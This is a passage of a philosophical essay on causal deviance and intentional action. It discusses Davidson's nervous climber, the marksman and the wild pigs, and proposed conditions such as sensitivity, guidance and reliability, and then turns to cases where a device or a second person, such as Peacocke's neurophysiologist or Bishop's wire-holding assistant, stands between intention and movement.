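# Causal deviance and whether an external device can undermine intentional action

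## Intentional action and causal deviance

Causal deviance is a problem in the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them. It arises when a person's intention causes the intended result, but in a way that means the person didn't bring it about intentionally. The textbook cases involve attacks of nerves and freak accidents. Recent work extends the problem to devices that stand between a person's intention and the movement that fulfils it. Philosophers disagree about when the person is still the one acting in such cases.

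### What makes a movement an action

When a woman raises her arm, her arm goes up. Her arm can also go up without her raising it, for instance when somebody tickles her in her sleep, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that her arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. Much of the philosophy of action is an attempt to answer this question.

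In this report, an intentional action is something an agent does on purpose. The most widely held account is the causal theory of action, which says that a movement is an intentional action if a fitting mental state, usually an intention, causes it in the right way.

Donald Davidson, the American philosopher who gave the causal theory of action its modern form in the 1960s, argued that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his argument with an example. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one at Gus's barber shop. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip. But suppose Larry in fact went for the haircut. Davidson proposed that this is true because the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for soda did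 not. Philosophers who reject the causal theory need another account of the difference.

Davidson also holds that whether an action is intentional depends on how it is described. In his *Freedom to Act* (1973), a customer at a Paris newsstand mistakes a drachma for a franc and puts it down, and the seller responds with some colourful slang. The customer has put down a coin, put down a drachma and provoked the slang. For Davidson these are three descriptions of one action, which is intentional only under the first. That is enough to make it an action, because on his view a person acts if and only if what they do is intentional under *some* description.

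### The climber who lets go

Davidson also gave the example that raised a problem for his own theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, and the other man falls.

To see why this is a problem, it helps to have the simple version of the theory in front of one, without the phrase "in the right way". Speaks (2009), in *Objections to Davidson's early causal theory*, sets out three conditions for doing something intentionally, and once one strikes that phrase from the last of them the climber meets them all:

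1. *The agent is in favour of actions of a certain kind.* The climber wants to do something that will free him of the weight and danger.
2. *The agent believes that this particular action would be of that kind.* He knows that loosening his hold on the rope would free him.
3. *The want and the belief cause the agent to do it.* They are what unnerves him, and being unnerved is what loosens his hand.

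So on the simple theory, Davidson's climber let go intentionally. Yet he "never chose to loosen his hold", and he had no control over his fingers.

The third condition holds even though the climber's want opened his hand only by making him nervous. A deliberate letting-go also has intermediate steps, since signals travel down the arm and muscles change their tension before any finger moves. If an intermediate step were enough to break the connection, nobody would ever do anything. One might object that the want must cause him to *let go*, in the full sense in which letting go is something a person does. That is true, but the causal theorist is trying to explain this notion and so can't use it in the explanation.

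Requiring a definite intention, where the climber had only a wish, is a more promising reply, but it doesn't remove the problem. Davidson saw that adding a further want, the want to loosen his hold, would only raise the question of how *that* want opened his hand. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, makes the same point about intentions, since one can retell the story so that the climber first decides to let go right now and only then loses control of his hands. Other cases include the intention from the start. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes a waiter who intends to startle his boss by knocking over a stack of glasses. The prospect of alarming his bad-tempered boss unsettles him so much that he staggers into the stack and knocks it over. In a case of Harry Frankfurt's, which Magill discusses alongside the climber's in *Actions,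 Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, a man at a party is to spill his drink as the signal for a robbery to begin. When the moment comes, his hands tremble from nervousness and the drink spills, so his accomplices get their signal on time even though he has not given it intentionally.

These cases show that an intention can cause the movement a person intended without the person acting intentionally. The theory therefore requires that the intention cause the movement "in the right way". Davidson kept those words in his later formula, called the result "incomplete and unsatisfactory", and despaired of ever spelling them out. Others have been more hopeful and have proposed solutions, but none is generally accepted.

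One could respond more bluntly by insisting that the climber did let go intentionally, or by giving up the causal theory. Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, mentions both responses and objects that they go against basic intuitions about agency. The evidence in this debate does consist largely of such intuitions, which is a weakness because they may be unreliable in strange cases, but in the climber's case they are about as firm as they get. Giving up the causal theory may not help much either, because some philosophers argue that its rivals face similar problems.

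### The marksman and the wild pigs

Davidson discussed the climber alongside another example, which he credited to Daniel Bennett. A man tries to kill someone by shooting at him. He misses widely, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The shooter wanted this man dead, and his attempt to kill him did cause the death. Still, it seems wrong, or at least doubtful, to say that he killed him intentionally.

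The hesitation here seems to arise because the marksman planned for the bullet to hit, but events departed from that plan after the gun went off. David Armstrong proposed in reply that an intended result must come about roughly along the lines of the agent's practical reasoning, which would rule out the case of the pigs. That proposal depends heavily on the word "roughly". Keil points out that every course of events departs a little from what the agent expected, and that people's plans leave out most of the detail, so a mismatch with the plan can't by itself make a causal chain deviant.

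Davidson was unsure whether anyone could repair the theory for cases like the marksman's. He was more pessimistic about the climber's case, and called the difficulty "insurmountable". Armstrong's idea helps less there because hardly anyone plans what the nerves in their forearm should do, the way they plan what a bullet should do. So when something goes wrong between the mind and the hand, there is little in the plan for the actual events to depart from.

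### Basic and consequential deviance

The two stories differ in the stage at which things go wrong. Stating this precisely requires the idea of a basic action, which is an action that the agent does not do by doing something else. Raising one's arm in the ordinary way is the standard example. Turning on a light is not basic, because one does it by flipping a switch. The same movement can be basic on one occasion and not on another. For example, a person whose left arm is paralysed can lift it by pushing it up with the right, and then only the movement of the right arm is basic. The notion comes from Arthur Danto, and Alvin Goldman refined it into the idea of what an agent can do simply at will.

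*Basic deviance* occurs between the intention and the movement, as with the climber, the waiter and the man at the party. *Consequential deviance* occurs later, between something the agent has already done and the result he intended by it, as with the marksman. Other writers distinguish internal from external causal chains, or primary from secondary deviance, and these distinctions are mostly equivalent to this one.

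The talk of "internal" chains can mislead, because the line between the two kinds of deviance falls where the basic action ends, not at the skin. Keil reports an example from Ralf Stoecker about a man who tries to cure his own nausea with an injection. The substance is useless, but he handles the needle so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, and the vomiting cures him. The deviation happens entirely inside his body, but the case is still like that of the wild pigs, because by then he has already acted by sticking a needle into himself. One therefore can't classify an implant or an external machine just by its location.

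Philosophers also disagree about which actions are basic. Some hold that only inner acts of will are basic, and that the arm's going up is a consequence of such an act. If they are right, anything that goes wrong between the act of will and the arm's movement is consequential deviance, and the agent has at least willed something. Yashin sets this view aside and assumes that simple bodily actions involve no separate act of will. Goldman, too, counted ordinary voluntary movements as basic. On this more common assumption, a failure before the arm moves can mean that the agent did not act at all.

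This is why basic deviance is the kind that matters when something interferes with a person's movements. Even if the pigs' involvement means that the marksman did not kill his victim intentionally, he still intentionally pulled the trigger and shot at a man. As Keil puts it, the gunman can fall back on a more basic description of his deed. The climber cannot, because there is no description of his hand's loosening under which he did it intentionally. By Davidson's own test, the loosening was therefore not an action of his, and the attack of nerves leaves him doing nothing intentionally at that moment.

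### Acting intentionally, acting freely and being to blame

The claims "he didn't do it intentionally", "he wasn't free" and "it wasn't his fault" can each be true without the others, though it is easy to mistakenly infer the second or third from the first.

Whether someone acts intentionally is a separate question from whether they act freely. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint does so intentionally, to stay alive, but many people would say that she doesn't act freely. Derk Pereboom imagines a more contrived case, in which a team of neuroscientists can influence Professor Plum's brain from a distance. Just before Plum begins to deliberate, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, which ensures that he will decide to murder a Ms. White. Pereboom means this to be a case in which Plum acts intentionally but is neither free nor responsible. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct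 Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, replies that, under this kind of interference, Plum doesn't even act intentionally.

A person can also act on purpose without having an alternative. Davidson considered a person who chooses to do something that outside forces would have made happen anyway. He argued that if those forces had brought it about, the person would not have done it intentionally. So whether the agent does it intentionally is still up to him, even when the outcome isn't.

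Blame and intention can also occur separately. Most intentional actions call for no blame. Hornsby (1998), in *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law*, notes that people can be responsible for an effect even when nothing they did intentionally brought it about, and mentions recklessness, negligence and strict liability (liability without any need to prove fault) as legal ideas that cover such cases. The climber might be at fault if he had known for years that he panics on exposed rock and had told nobody. His companion's family could reasonably blame him for his silence rather than for intentionally letting go.

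Deciding whether a movement was an intentional action therefore does not, by itself, settle whether anyone is to blame, but it does determine which questions we can go on to ask. If the climber did not act when his hand opened, it makes no sense to ask whether he let go freely, and any blame must be for something else.

Suppose a device enters the path from a person's intention to the movement of their hand, and the hand opens just as they meant it to, since a failed movement would make the case too easy. Is the movement still their intentional action? Muscles lie on the same path and leave the action intentional, but an attack of nerves there can prevent this. A device might resemble either, and Buckareff holds that even a mindless fail-safe can have the same effect as the nerves if it carries out its designer's wishes.

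## What the link between intention and movement must do

The climber's intention to let go can loosen his grip through the normal working of a healthy arm or through an attack of nerves, but he lets go intentionally only in the first case. Causal theorists have to explain this difference. They can't just say that he lacks control in the second case, because control over one's movements is part of what they are trying to explain. Keil takes this rule from the philosopher John Bishop and complains that many proposed solutions break it.

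The fairest test of the solutions is the version of the story in which the climber has already decided to let go when nervousness makes him lose his grip.

### Leaving no room for the nerves

In the 1980s Myles Brand and John Searle tried to close the gap in which the panic occurs by distinguishing two kinds of intention. A climber may decide at breakfast to drop his companion that afternoon, but he must then also intend to open his hand *now*. Brand, as Yashin reports, calls these the distal and the proximal intention, while Searle calls them the prior intention and the intention-in-action. On their view, only the intention to act now can cause an action, and it must be the movement's nearest mental cause. The climber fails this condition because his panic comes between his decision and the opening of his hand.

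If "immediately" means that nothing may come between the intention and the movement, the condition rules out every action, since a nerve signal takes time to reach the fingers. Keil objects to Brand along these lines. He also cites Bishop, who doubts that asking for the *next* cause makes any more sense than asking for the next point on a line. Requiring only that the intention be the nearest *mental* cause avoids these objections but counts some unintentional movements as intentional. Suppose the climber's decision directly causes a spasm in his forearm, without frightening him, and the spasm opens his fingers. No other mental state has come between the decision and the movement, yet he has not let go intentionally.

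### Sensitivity

Christopher Peacocke's 1979 proposal, known as "differential explanation", requires the movement to be a function of what the agent intends, so that a slightly different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. It sets no limit on the number of steps between the intention and the movement.

Suppose a woman intends to slide her hand a certain distance along a table. In one case her arm is healthy, and in the other her intention sets off a nervous jerk.

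| Distance she intends | Healthy arm | Nervous arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| 20 cm | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| 30 cm | 30 cm | 20 cm |

If *i* is the distance she intends and *m* the distance her hand travels, both in centimetres, then *m* = *i* in the healthy arm, while in the nervous arm *m* = 20 whatever *i* is. (A constant is also a function, so the word "correspondingly" matters.) When she intends 20 centimetres, her intention causes the movement in both arms, and the hand travels the same distance. The arms differ in how far the hand would have travelled if she had intended 10 or 30.

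A movement can be sensitive to an intention without being accurate. If her tired arm travels 9, 18 and 27 centimetres, it misses every time, but the distance still varies with what she intends, and she is clearly the one moving it. When nervousness moves her arm, it travels exactly the right distance in one case, but that distance doesn't depend on what she intends at all.

Fingers can let go of a rope sooner or later, gently or with a jerk, even though letting go looks all-or-nothing. Had the climber intended to pay the rope out slowly, his hand would still have sprung open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that his hand would not have responded to changes in the situation either. He would have released the rope the same way if it had been stickier, or if he had noticed a safety latch fastening it to his hips.

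The dependence has to be this detailed because a rough dependence exists even in the climber's case. Markus Schlosser, who defends a related account, argues that the climber's intention causes his hand to move, but not in virtue of its content, because the nervousness in between has no content of its own. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, replies that the content matters a great deal, because an intention to have a drink after the climb would hardly have unnerved the man, and a nervous man can be expected to lose his grip. I think this counts against Schlosser's wording but not against Peacocke's condition, since what the climber intends affects whether he panics but not how his fingers then move.

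The sensitivity condition has more trouble with a stranger case, in which longer movements frighten the woman more, and her fear happens to jerk her arm 10 centimetres when she intends 10, 20 when she intends 20, and so on. Her movement now varies with her intention, but it still seems to be something that happens to her. A defender of sensitivity could answer that if the match extended to every speed and direction as well, fear would simply have become her way of moving her arm. That answer is less odd than it sounds, but it shows how much the condition leaves to our judgement about which variations matter. The condition would also be met if another person faithfully carried out her intentions.

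Keil objects instead that a claim about what *other* intentions would have brought about goes beyond Davidson's account of causation as a relation between two particular events, however one describes them. This is true, but it may only show that Davidson's original theory had too few resources. Keil also objects that the agent can't know such things when deliberating. It's unclear why the agent would need to, since people raise their arms without knowing which muscles they use.

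### Guidance

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), which Di Nucci quotes at length, Harry Frankfurt argues that whether a movement is an action depends on whether it is under the person's guidance while it occurs. He thought it a mistake to look for the mark of action in the movement's causes at all.

He builds this up from a broader notion. Behaviour is *purposive* if its course is subject to adjustments that compensate for interfering forces, and if whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. A gust of wind explains why a cyclist swerves left, but not why she then steers back to the right. Purposive behaviour need not be action. In an example of Frankfurt's that Carafa recounts, a person's pupils widen when the light fades, which is purposive although the person doesn't guide it. For behaviour to be an action, the agent must guide it.

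Guidance doesn't require the agent to intervene. Frankfurt imagines a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the brake or turns the wheel. The car still moves under his guidance, because he is prepared to intervene and could do so more or less effectively.

Sensitivity concerns the other intentions an agent might have had, whereas guidance concerns what the agent can still do once the movement has begun. Suppose the woman at the table intends to move her hand 20 centimetres, and after 8 centimetres somebody knocks it back to the 5-centimetre mark. If she is guiding her hand, it covers the remaining 15 centimetres. If the movement is only a jerk, her hand stops wherever the force runs out. The climber isn't guiding his fingers, because he can't close them again once they have started to open.

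One can accept much of this and remain a causal theorist. Irving Thalberg and others require the intention to *sustain* the movement as well as set it off, and Searle requires it to stay effective throughout. Keil points out that this can't hold for what happens outside the body, because a marksman has no influence on his bullet once he has fired. Very fast bodily movements raise a similar problem. A flick of the finger may be over before any correction could reach the muscle, yet people flick their fingers on purpose. One would have to say that guiding the start of such a movement is enough.

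It is harder to say whose guidance it is. Frankfurt holds that when we act, the regulating mechanism's activity *is* our guidance of the movement, not something we also have to guide. This avoids a regress in which we would have to guide our guiding, but it gives us no way to tell which mechanisms are ours. We already know the answer for pupils and fingers, but we might not for a machine that steadies someone's hand.

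### Function and reliability

Berent Enç looked to biology for the missing standard. As Yashin describes his view, intentions have to lead to their results in the way their evolutionary function requires, and a deviant chain is a kind of bodily malfunction. The climber's case fits this view, since the connection between deciding to open one's hand and opening it presumably didn't evolve to work by way of panic. But we have to judge the connection as a whole, because trembling and sweating may be what a frightened body evolved to do, and each part could be working properly while the climber loses his grip.

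Alvin Goldman had suggested leaving the details of the normal route to neurophysiologists. Keil answers that they could look for a physiological anomaly only after someone had told them which cases were deviant, and that otherwise they might see nothing odd in the climber's body. Enç at least gives a reason for calling one route normal.

New connections are awkward for him, however. Suppose a surgeon restores movement to a paralysed arm by rerouting a nerve. Evolution did not select that route, yet the patient seems to bend her elbow intentionally. Roloff's recent version appeals to how such intentions have worked in the agent's own cognitive system instead of to the history of the species. That helps explain why the patient's hundredth movement counts as an action, but not obviously why her first does, and it would be odd if only the hundredth counted when the same nerve and muscle produced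 both. Enç and Roloff could perhaps reply that each part keeps its old function in its new place.

Joshua Shepherd considers what would happen across a range of similar circumstances, without appealing to the history. According to Yashin, Shepherd sets two conditions. The intention must be general enough for the agent to perform similar actions consistently in comparable situations, and the path from intention to outcome must produce similar results regularly enough. If the climber decided to let go on a hundred similar occasions, a healthy arm would open his hand on nearly all of them. His nervousness might open it on a few, and on the others make him freeze or cling to the rope.

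A climber whose panic opened his hand every time would still not be letting go intentionally. Conversely, a woman recovering from a stroke may manage to lift a finger on only one try in ten, but on that try she surely does lift it. Shepherd could treat as "similar" only the circumstances in which her damaged nerves conduct the signal, but the same move would let us consider only the afternoons on which panic opens the climber's hand. Without some independent limit on which circumstances are relevant, one can make almost any causal chain count as reliable.

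Jesús Aguilar's proposal might supply such a limit. He starts with the agent's repertoire, the types of action the agent can perform, and looks for the mechanisms that enable the agent to perform them. Panic is presumably not one of the mechanisms that enable anyone to release a rope. Yashin, who favours reliability accounts, concedes that this one isn't fully developed, because Aguilar doesn't say exactly how to identify the mechanisms.

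### Motor representations

Some philosophers hope to find the answer in motor representations, largely unconscious states that specify a movement's details and monitor it from moment to moment. The content of an intention to kneel can be put into a sentence, while the corresponding motor representation has a format suited to muscles and joints. The interface problem, as Butterfill and Sinigaglia call it, is to explain how the two come to match. On this approach, solving it would show what lies between an intention and a movement when all goes well.

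In *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?*, Chen (2025) examines four solutions to the problem of matching an intention with the right motor representation. Butterfill and Sinigaglia propose that an intention can have the form "do that", where "that" picks out an outcome by way of a motor representation, as when someone says "follow that route" while pointing to a line on a map. Mylopoulos and Pacherie add an intermediate layer of action concepts, which call up general motor patterns formed by past practice. Shepherd thinks some intentions have both propositional and motor content, and Ferretti and Caiani put intentions and motor representations in the same motor format. Chen objects that every solution except Shepherd's still needs something to do the matching. Shepherd cites experiments in which people aim at a target, but Chen replies that these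 show a close tie between intentions and motor representations and only indirectly support the claim that some intentions have both kinds of content.

Chen then argues that deviance remains possible even if one of the four succeeds. John intends to go down on one knee to propose. His motor representation of kneeling is entirely normal, but cramps caused by the stress lower him to his knee, so smoothly that he notices nothing. Jun, a golfer, is so anxious about his swing that his muscles tense and relax in exactly the pattern of his usual stroke. Chen also describes Jane, who intends to raise her hand at a talk when a spasm from an unrelated neurological condition raises it.

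Jane's case isn't one of causal deviance. If the spasm has nothing to do with her intention, then her intention didn't cause her arm to rise, and no causal theorist would count the rising as her action. John's and Jun's intentions contribute to what happens, through stress and anxiety. But John's motor representation doesn't seem to produce his movement, since Chen stipulates that the cramps do. A causal theorist can therefore exclude his case by requiring that the motor representation *produce* the movement. A sensitivity requirement would exclude it too, if the cramps would have dropped him in the same way had he meant to kneel more slowly.

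We can repair the example by having the stress produce the motor representation, which then moves John's legs in the normal way. The accident now lies between his intention and his motor representation, so adding a requirement about what happens after that point won't remove it. Chen is therefore right that motor representations don't solve the problem by themselves, although that doesn't discredit causal theories in general. As a way forward, Chen draws on Wayne Wu to suggest that intentions merely bias our movements by directing attention. But biasing a movement is, on the face of it, a way of affecting it, and an intention might also do that through panic.

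### Doubts about the whole search

Davidson had a general reason, beyond the failure of particular attempts, to despair of spelling out the phrase "in the right way". If we could list conditions that excluded every deviant chain, he argued, we would no longer need to mention causes. We would have a law that whenever these conditions hold, there is an intentional action of a certain kind. Davidson believed that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical, so he concluded that no such list exists. In the passage that Keil quotes, he calls the unavoidable mention of causality "a cloak for ignorance".

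This argument has force against anyone who wants conditions without exceptions. But sensitivity and reliability come in degrees, and a philosopher who proposes them may accept an account with borderline cases. Our notion of acting intentionally probably has borderline cases too.

Keil shares Davidson's pessimism but also asks what deviant chains deviate *from*. He compares an intention to a novel. Flaubert doesn't tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about it, and an intention likewise leaves open most details of how things will go. Keil concludes that the agent can say "I didn't mean to do it like that" only afterwards. On his view, a deviant chain departs from the course of events that would have matched the agent's intention as he specifies it in retrospect. To keep agents from saying whatever suits them, Keil borrows Christoph Lumer's test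 of whether the agent would have gone about it differently if he had known of the complication beforehand. A footballer whose shot brushes the goalkeeper's glove on its way in would not have shot differently, so he scored intentionally.

This works better for shots than for the opening of a hand. Someone who badly wants his hand to open might go ahead even if he knew that a spasm would open it, but the spasm would still not be his action. Keil himself suspects that basic deviance is the easier kind to handle, contrary to Davidson's view. He mentions Alfred Mele's imagined agents, whose motor system shuts down whenever anything alien interferes with normal guidance, so they could never suffer the climber's mishap. Mele leaves open whether human beings are built that way, but if they are, physiology might after all mark where a basic action fails.

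Di Nucci draws the more radical conclusion that philosophers should give up the causal theory and build on guidance instead. He says the climber and the wild pigs trouble us because in both cases the agent lacks control. If control is necessary for action, then being caused by the right mental states isn't sufficient. Adding detail to the agent's plan won't help. In one of his examples, Ian fires at Jen, and an invisible superhero takes hold of the bullet halfway and steers it to the exact spot Ian had in mind. Everything goes as Ian planned, but Di Nucci holds that the superhero killed Jen and Ian did not.

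Di Nucci does not deny that actions have causes, and he allows that causal mechanisms may make up guidance. He rejects the idea that the causes must be states, such as intentions, whose content fits the action. A causalist can therefore agree that control is necessary and reply that "in the right way" was always a placeholder for control. Sensitivity and sustained causation are attempts to explain control in causal terms. Di Nucci admits that such a reply is possible in principle, so his case against the causal theory depends on whether these attempts succeed.

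Mele makes this point with Frankfurt's own driver. He asks how the man could be *satisfied* with the car's speed and direction unless he wanted or intended something about them. It seems natural to say that he coasts because he wants to. Di Nucci answers that this is only one possibility, since the driver may intend just to get home and have no intention about coasting. He also appeals to Carolina Sartorio's work on omissions, which holds that a person fails to do something because of what she did *not* intend, not because she intended to refrain. But even if this is right, the intention to get home still affects how the driver guides the car. A driver who wanted to end up in the ditch would correct its course quite differently. One has to know what the agent is after to know what counts as a deviation that needs correcting, so it is hard to see how guidance could do without intentions altogether.

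Some critics of causal theories explain actions by the agent's goals and deny that this explanation is causal. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, argues that every case of causal deviance is a problem for them too. Suppose Robyn wants to scare her cat off the windowsill by waving her hand, but the thought of the cat's claws makes her hand shake, and the shaking scares it off. Her goal helps to explain why her hand moved, yet she didn't move the cat intentionally. So these critics also need to say how a goal must explain a movement for the action to be intentional. Barry's argument has less force against Di Nucci, whose account includes control from the start, but Di Nucci then has to explain what makes the control the agent's own.

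### Something foreign in the link

Suppose the climber wears a motorised glove that opens his fingers when sensors on his forearm detect his intention to let go. Immediacy requires that no other mental state come between his intention and the movement, so a device without mental states could never fail that test. To test sensitivity, one would check whether the glove follows his intention to open his hand slowly, or only halfway. To test guidance, one would check whether it responds when he changes his mind while his fingers are moving. To test reliability, one would try it on wet ropes and cold mornings. Followers of Enç would ask what the glove is for, but they would first have to decide whether a designer's purpose can take the place of an evolved function.

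These requirements can give different results for the same device. A glove that springs open at full force whenever the climber intends to let go, however gently he means to do it, may be perfectly reliable and work as designed, but it is neither sensitive to the details of his intention nor under his guidance. A more sophisticated glove might follow his intention closely and also correct his grip faster than he could, which would leave open how much of the regulation was his.

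## When another person carries out the intention

To see how a foreign link might undermine an action, it helps to start with another person, who, unlike a motorised glove, has intentions. Christopher Peacocke, who proposed the sensitivity condition, also devised the best-known case in which meeting that condition doesn't seem to be enough for intentional action.

### The neurophysiologist who reads intentions

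A neurophysiologist knows a patient's brain so well that he can tell what she intends to do. He decides to carry out her intentions himself by stimulating the nerves to her muscles. When she intends to reach for a glass of water, he sees this and sends exactly the impulses the movement requires, and her hand reaches the glass and closes around it just as she intended.

Peacocke denied that the patient performs an intentional action here. Buckareff reports widespread agreement about cases of this type and cites John Bishop, Myles Brand and Berent Enç alongside Peacocke.

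Yet the movement passes the sensitivity test. If she had intended to reach more slowly, or with the other hand, he would have sent different impulses and her body would have moved accordingly. This assumes that the neurophysiologist has resolved to match whatever she intends. If he only wanted to see her pick up a glass, and was waiting until she happened to intend it, a different intention would have produced no movement.

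The patient's arm might even follow her intentions more closely than a healthy arm would. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, discusses Scott Sehon's example of a baseball pitcher who tries to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and succeeds. His arm might well have moved at the same speed if he had aimed for 69 or 71, but he still moves it intentionally. A skilled neurophysiologist could move the patient's arm at a different speed for each of those intentions. So if the patient isn't acting, it can't be because her movements match her intentions too roughly.

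Bishop calls causal chains like this one, which run through a second agent's intentional action, "heteromesial" (roughly, "with another in the middle"). They differ from ordinary cases of getting someone else to do something. If the patient asks a nurse for the glass, the chain begins with her own action of asking and ends with the nurse's action. Aguilar points out in *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* that in Peacocke's case the chain is supposed to produce the *first* person's basic action with the second person's help. The patient has not asked for anything. If reaching for the glass isn't something she does, she has only intended to do it and, like the climber, has performed no more basic action.

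### The assistant who holds the wires

Bishop's second example suggests that a person can still act when the path from their intention to their movement depends on what another person does. A patient can move only with the help of a prosthetic connection, part of which lies outside her skull. A wire in it breaks, and an assistant holds the broken ends together until somebody can solder them. While the assistant is holding them, the patient reaches for her glass of water.

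Here it seems clear that she reaches for it intentionally. The assistant also acts intentionally, and her arm would not move otherwise, but this seems to threaten her action no more than the solder will. Her movement is sensitive to her intention both here and in the neurophysiologist's case, so sensitivity can't explain why we judge the two differently. Aguilar presents this as a puzzle for anyone who accepts the usual verdict on the neurophysiologist. The assistant has the same causal role as the patient's own nerves, but the neurophysiologist also connects her intention to her muscles, so it is unclear why only the neurophysiologist should prevent her from acting.

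### Peacocke's ban

Peacocke responded by adding a requirement that the chain from intention to movement "should not run through the intentions of another person". Magill explains that Peacocke's reason, which came from David Pears, was that we think of agents as the originators of their actions, and the neurophysiologist case greatly strains that idea.

Brand held a similar principle, that nobody can perform another person's action. Other people may coax, threaten or even hypnotise someone into acting, but the action is still that person's own. Buckareff reports that Brand took *every* causal chain that runs through a second agent to defeat the first person's agency. That would presumably include the chain the assistant keeps intact. Oddly, the patient would then not be acting while the assistant held the wires, but would start acting once someone had soldered them, even though her arm responded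 to her intentions in the same way throughout.

Brand's principle doesn't require this. It implies that if the reaching is the patient's action, then she performs it and the neurophysiologist can't perform it for her. He performs his own action by stimulating her nerves, but the principle leaves open whether she is acting as well. To show that she isn't, one needs a reason to think that his action displaces hers.

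Aguilar similarly objects that Peacocke's ban is arbitrary. Causal theorists normally accept that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third, even when one of the events is somebody's action. So if the patient's intention causes the neurophysiologist to act, and his action causes her arm to move, her intention causes her arm to move. A causal theorist who refuses to count the movement as hers should be able to explain what is wrong with a causal link that includes another person's action.

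Bishop used the assistant as a counterexample to the ban, but Magill replies that the ban doesn't apply to the assistant. The patient can't reach for her glass unless the assistant intends to hold the wires, but her intention produces the movement through the wires, not through his intention. In the neurophysiologist's case, her intention leads him to form his own intention, which moves her arm.

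This reply seems right. The assistant may have taken hold of the wires before the patient decided anything, and he needn't know what she is about to do. Magill supports the point with a case in which an intervener puts a switch in the path and sometimes uses it to block a movement. The movements he permits still seem to be the patient's own, just as a person in restraints can act in whatever ways the restraints allow.

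The ban can separate the two original cases, but it doesn't provide the explanation Aguilar demands. Magill's explanation depends on his own theory, in which a mechanism he calls the Will produces our actions. The Will responds to our desires and judgements in a pattern that our training and habits have shaped, and he argues that a route through somebody else's intentions would destroy this responsiveness. But he also considers an intervener who takes account of the agent's established pattern and produces exactly the behaviour she would have produced anyway. Her habits then affect her behaviour as they did before, but through another person. For such cases he relies mostly on Peacocke's original idea that actions must originate with the agent, and it's hard to say what "originate" means here beyond "not run through someone else".

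### Pre-empting control

Bishop thought that a second agent's involvement only sometimes prevents the movement from being the first agent's action. The second agent may be part of the mechanism by which the first agent controls her body, as the assistant is. But sometimes, Bishop wrote, the second agent "preempts or blocks the agent's exercise of direct control", and is then "no mere cog". The first agent then has indirect control at best. A *pre-emptive intervention* is one that takes over control of the movement instead of passing on the first agent's control. The agreement that Buckareff reports is about interventions of this kind, and there is no such agreement about second-agent chains in general.

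This idea fits both cases and gives a reason for treating them differently. But a causal theorist must explain control, and in a passage that Shepherd quotes, Bishop equated exercising control with sensitivity. By that definition, the neurophysiologist's patient *is* exercising control.

Bishop concluded that the missing condition was feedback. To guide her hand to a glass, a healthy person needs information from her eyes, muscles and joints about where her hand is. When the assistant holds the wires, this information still reaches the patient's brain. In the other case, as Bishop understands it, the neurophysiologist has in effect disconnected her from her muscles, so he watches the arm and adjusts the impulses. A servo-system (a mechanism that corrects its own output by comparing it with a target) still steers the arm towards what she intended, but the information doesn't return to her.

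Bishop therefore arrived at a full definition of basic intentional action, in his book *Natural Agency* (1989). A person M performs a basic intentional action of a given type if and only if:

1. M has a basic intention to perform an action of that type.
2. This intention causes M to produce behaviour of the kind that such an action involves, such as the rising of an arm in the case of raising one's arm.
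3. The causal mechanism that leads from the intention to the behaviour is sensitive.
4. If that mechanism involves feedback, the signal returns "to M's central mental processes if to anyone's".

Bishop put the last three conditions in a single clause, but they are easier to test separately. The fourth begins with "if" because some movements, such as a deliberate blink, are over too quickly for feedback to guide them. It ends with "if to anyone's" because the spinal cord makes some muscle adjustments without the signal reaching anybody's mind, and this shouldn't stop a movement from counting as intentional action. The condition excludes only chains in which the feedback goes to someone else's mind and not to the agent's.

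He called this proposal the "Final Breakthrough". If it worked, it would be a complete statement of what it is for an intention to cause a movement in the right way, which Davidson thought nobody could give.

### Too strict and too lenient

In his review *Natural Agency, by John Bishop*, Ruben says he thinks the book's account is the best of its kind, but doubts that the feedback condition is necessary for action. He slightly changes the case in which the assistant holds two nerve ends together, so that the right way of holding them depends on how the patient is moving. The assistant now has to watch her and adjust his hold as she moves, so he receives feedback about her movements, just as the neurophysiologist did.

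Ruben argues that if the patient acts when the helper holds the nerve still, she also acts when the helper has to adjust it. Suppose the repairers had joined the ends with a small device that made the same adjustments automatically. Nobody would say that installing the device had stopped her from acting, and the helper only does by hand what the device would do.

In Ruben's case the feedback goes to the helper "as well as to (or instead of)" the patient. If it goes to both of them, the fourth condition is met and the case is no problem for Bishop. If it goes only to the helper, the condition isn't met, and Bishop has to say that the patient is not acting. That seems too strict, because the helper is using the information to keep a connection open, not to decide where the patient's arm should go.

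Magill objects that the definition is also too lenient. Suppose the patient intends to blink, and the neurophysiologist detects this and triggers the impulse that closes her eyelids. He has pre-empted her control exactly as he did with her arm. But a blink needs no feedback, so the fourth condition doesn't rule this case out, and by Bishop's definition she has blinked intentionally. The objection is especially awkward for Bishop because he had himself noted that blinks are too fast for feedback.

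Magill also imagines a neurophysiologist who only starts movements and leaves the patient to guide them in the normal way. This case also satisfies the definition, which may give the right answer here because the patient can choose whether to continue a movement he has started, whereas she has no such opportunity with a blink.

Magill takes the blink to suggest that Bishop has replaced one kind of control with another. Feedback helps a person steer a movement while it is under way. In the neurophysiologist's case, the agent seemed to lack control over whether and how her body would move, and it is unclear why feedback should restore that.

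### Aguilar's objections

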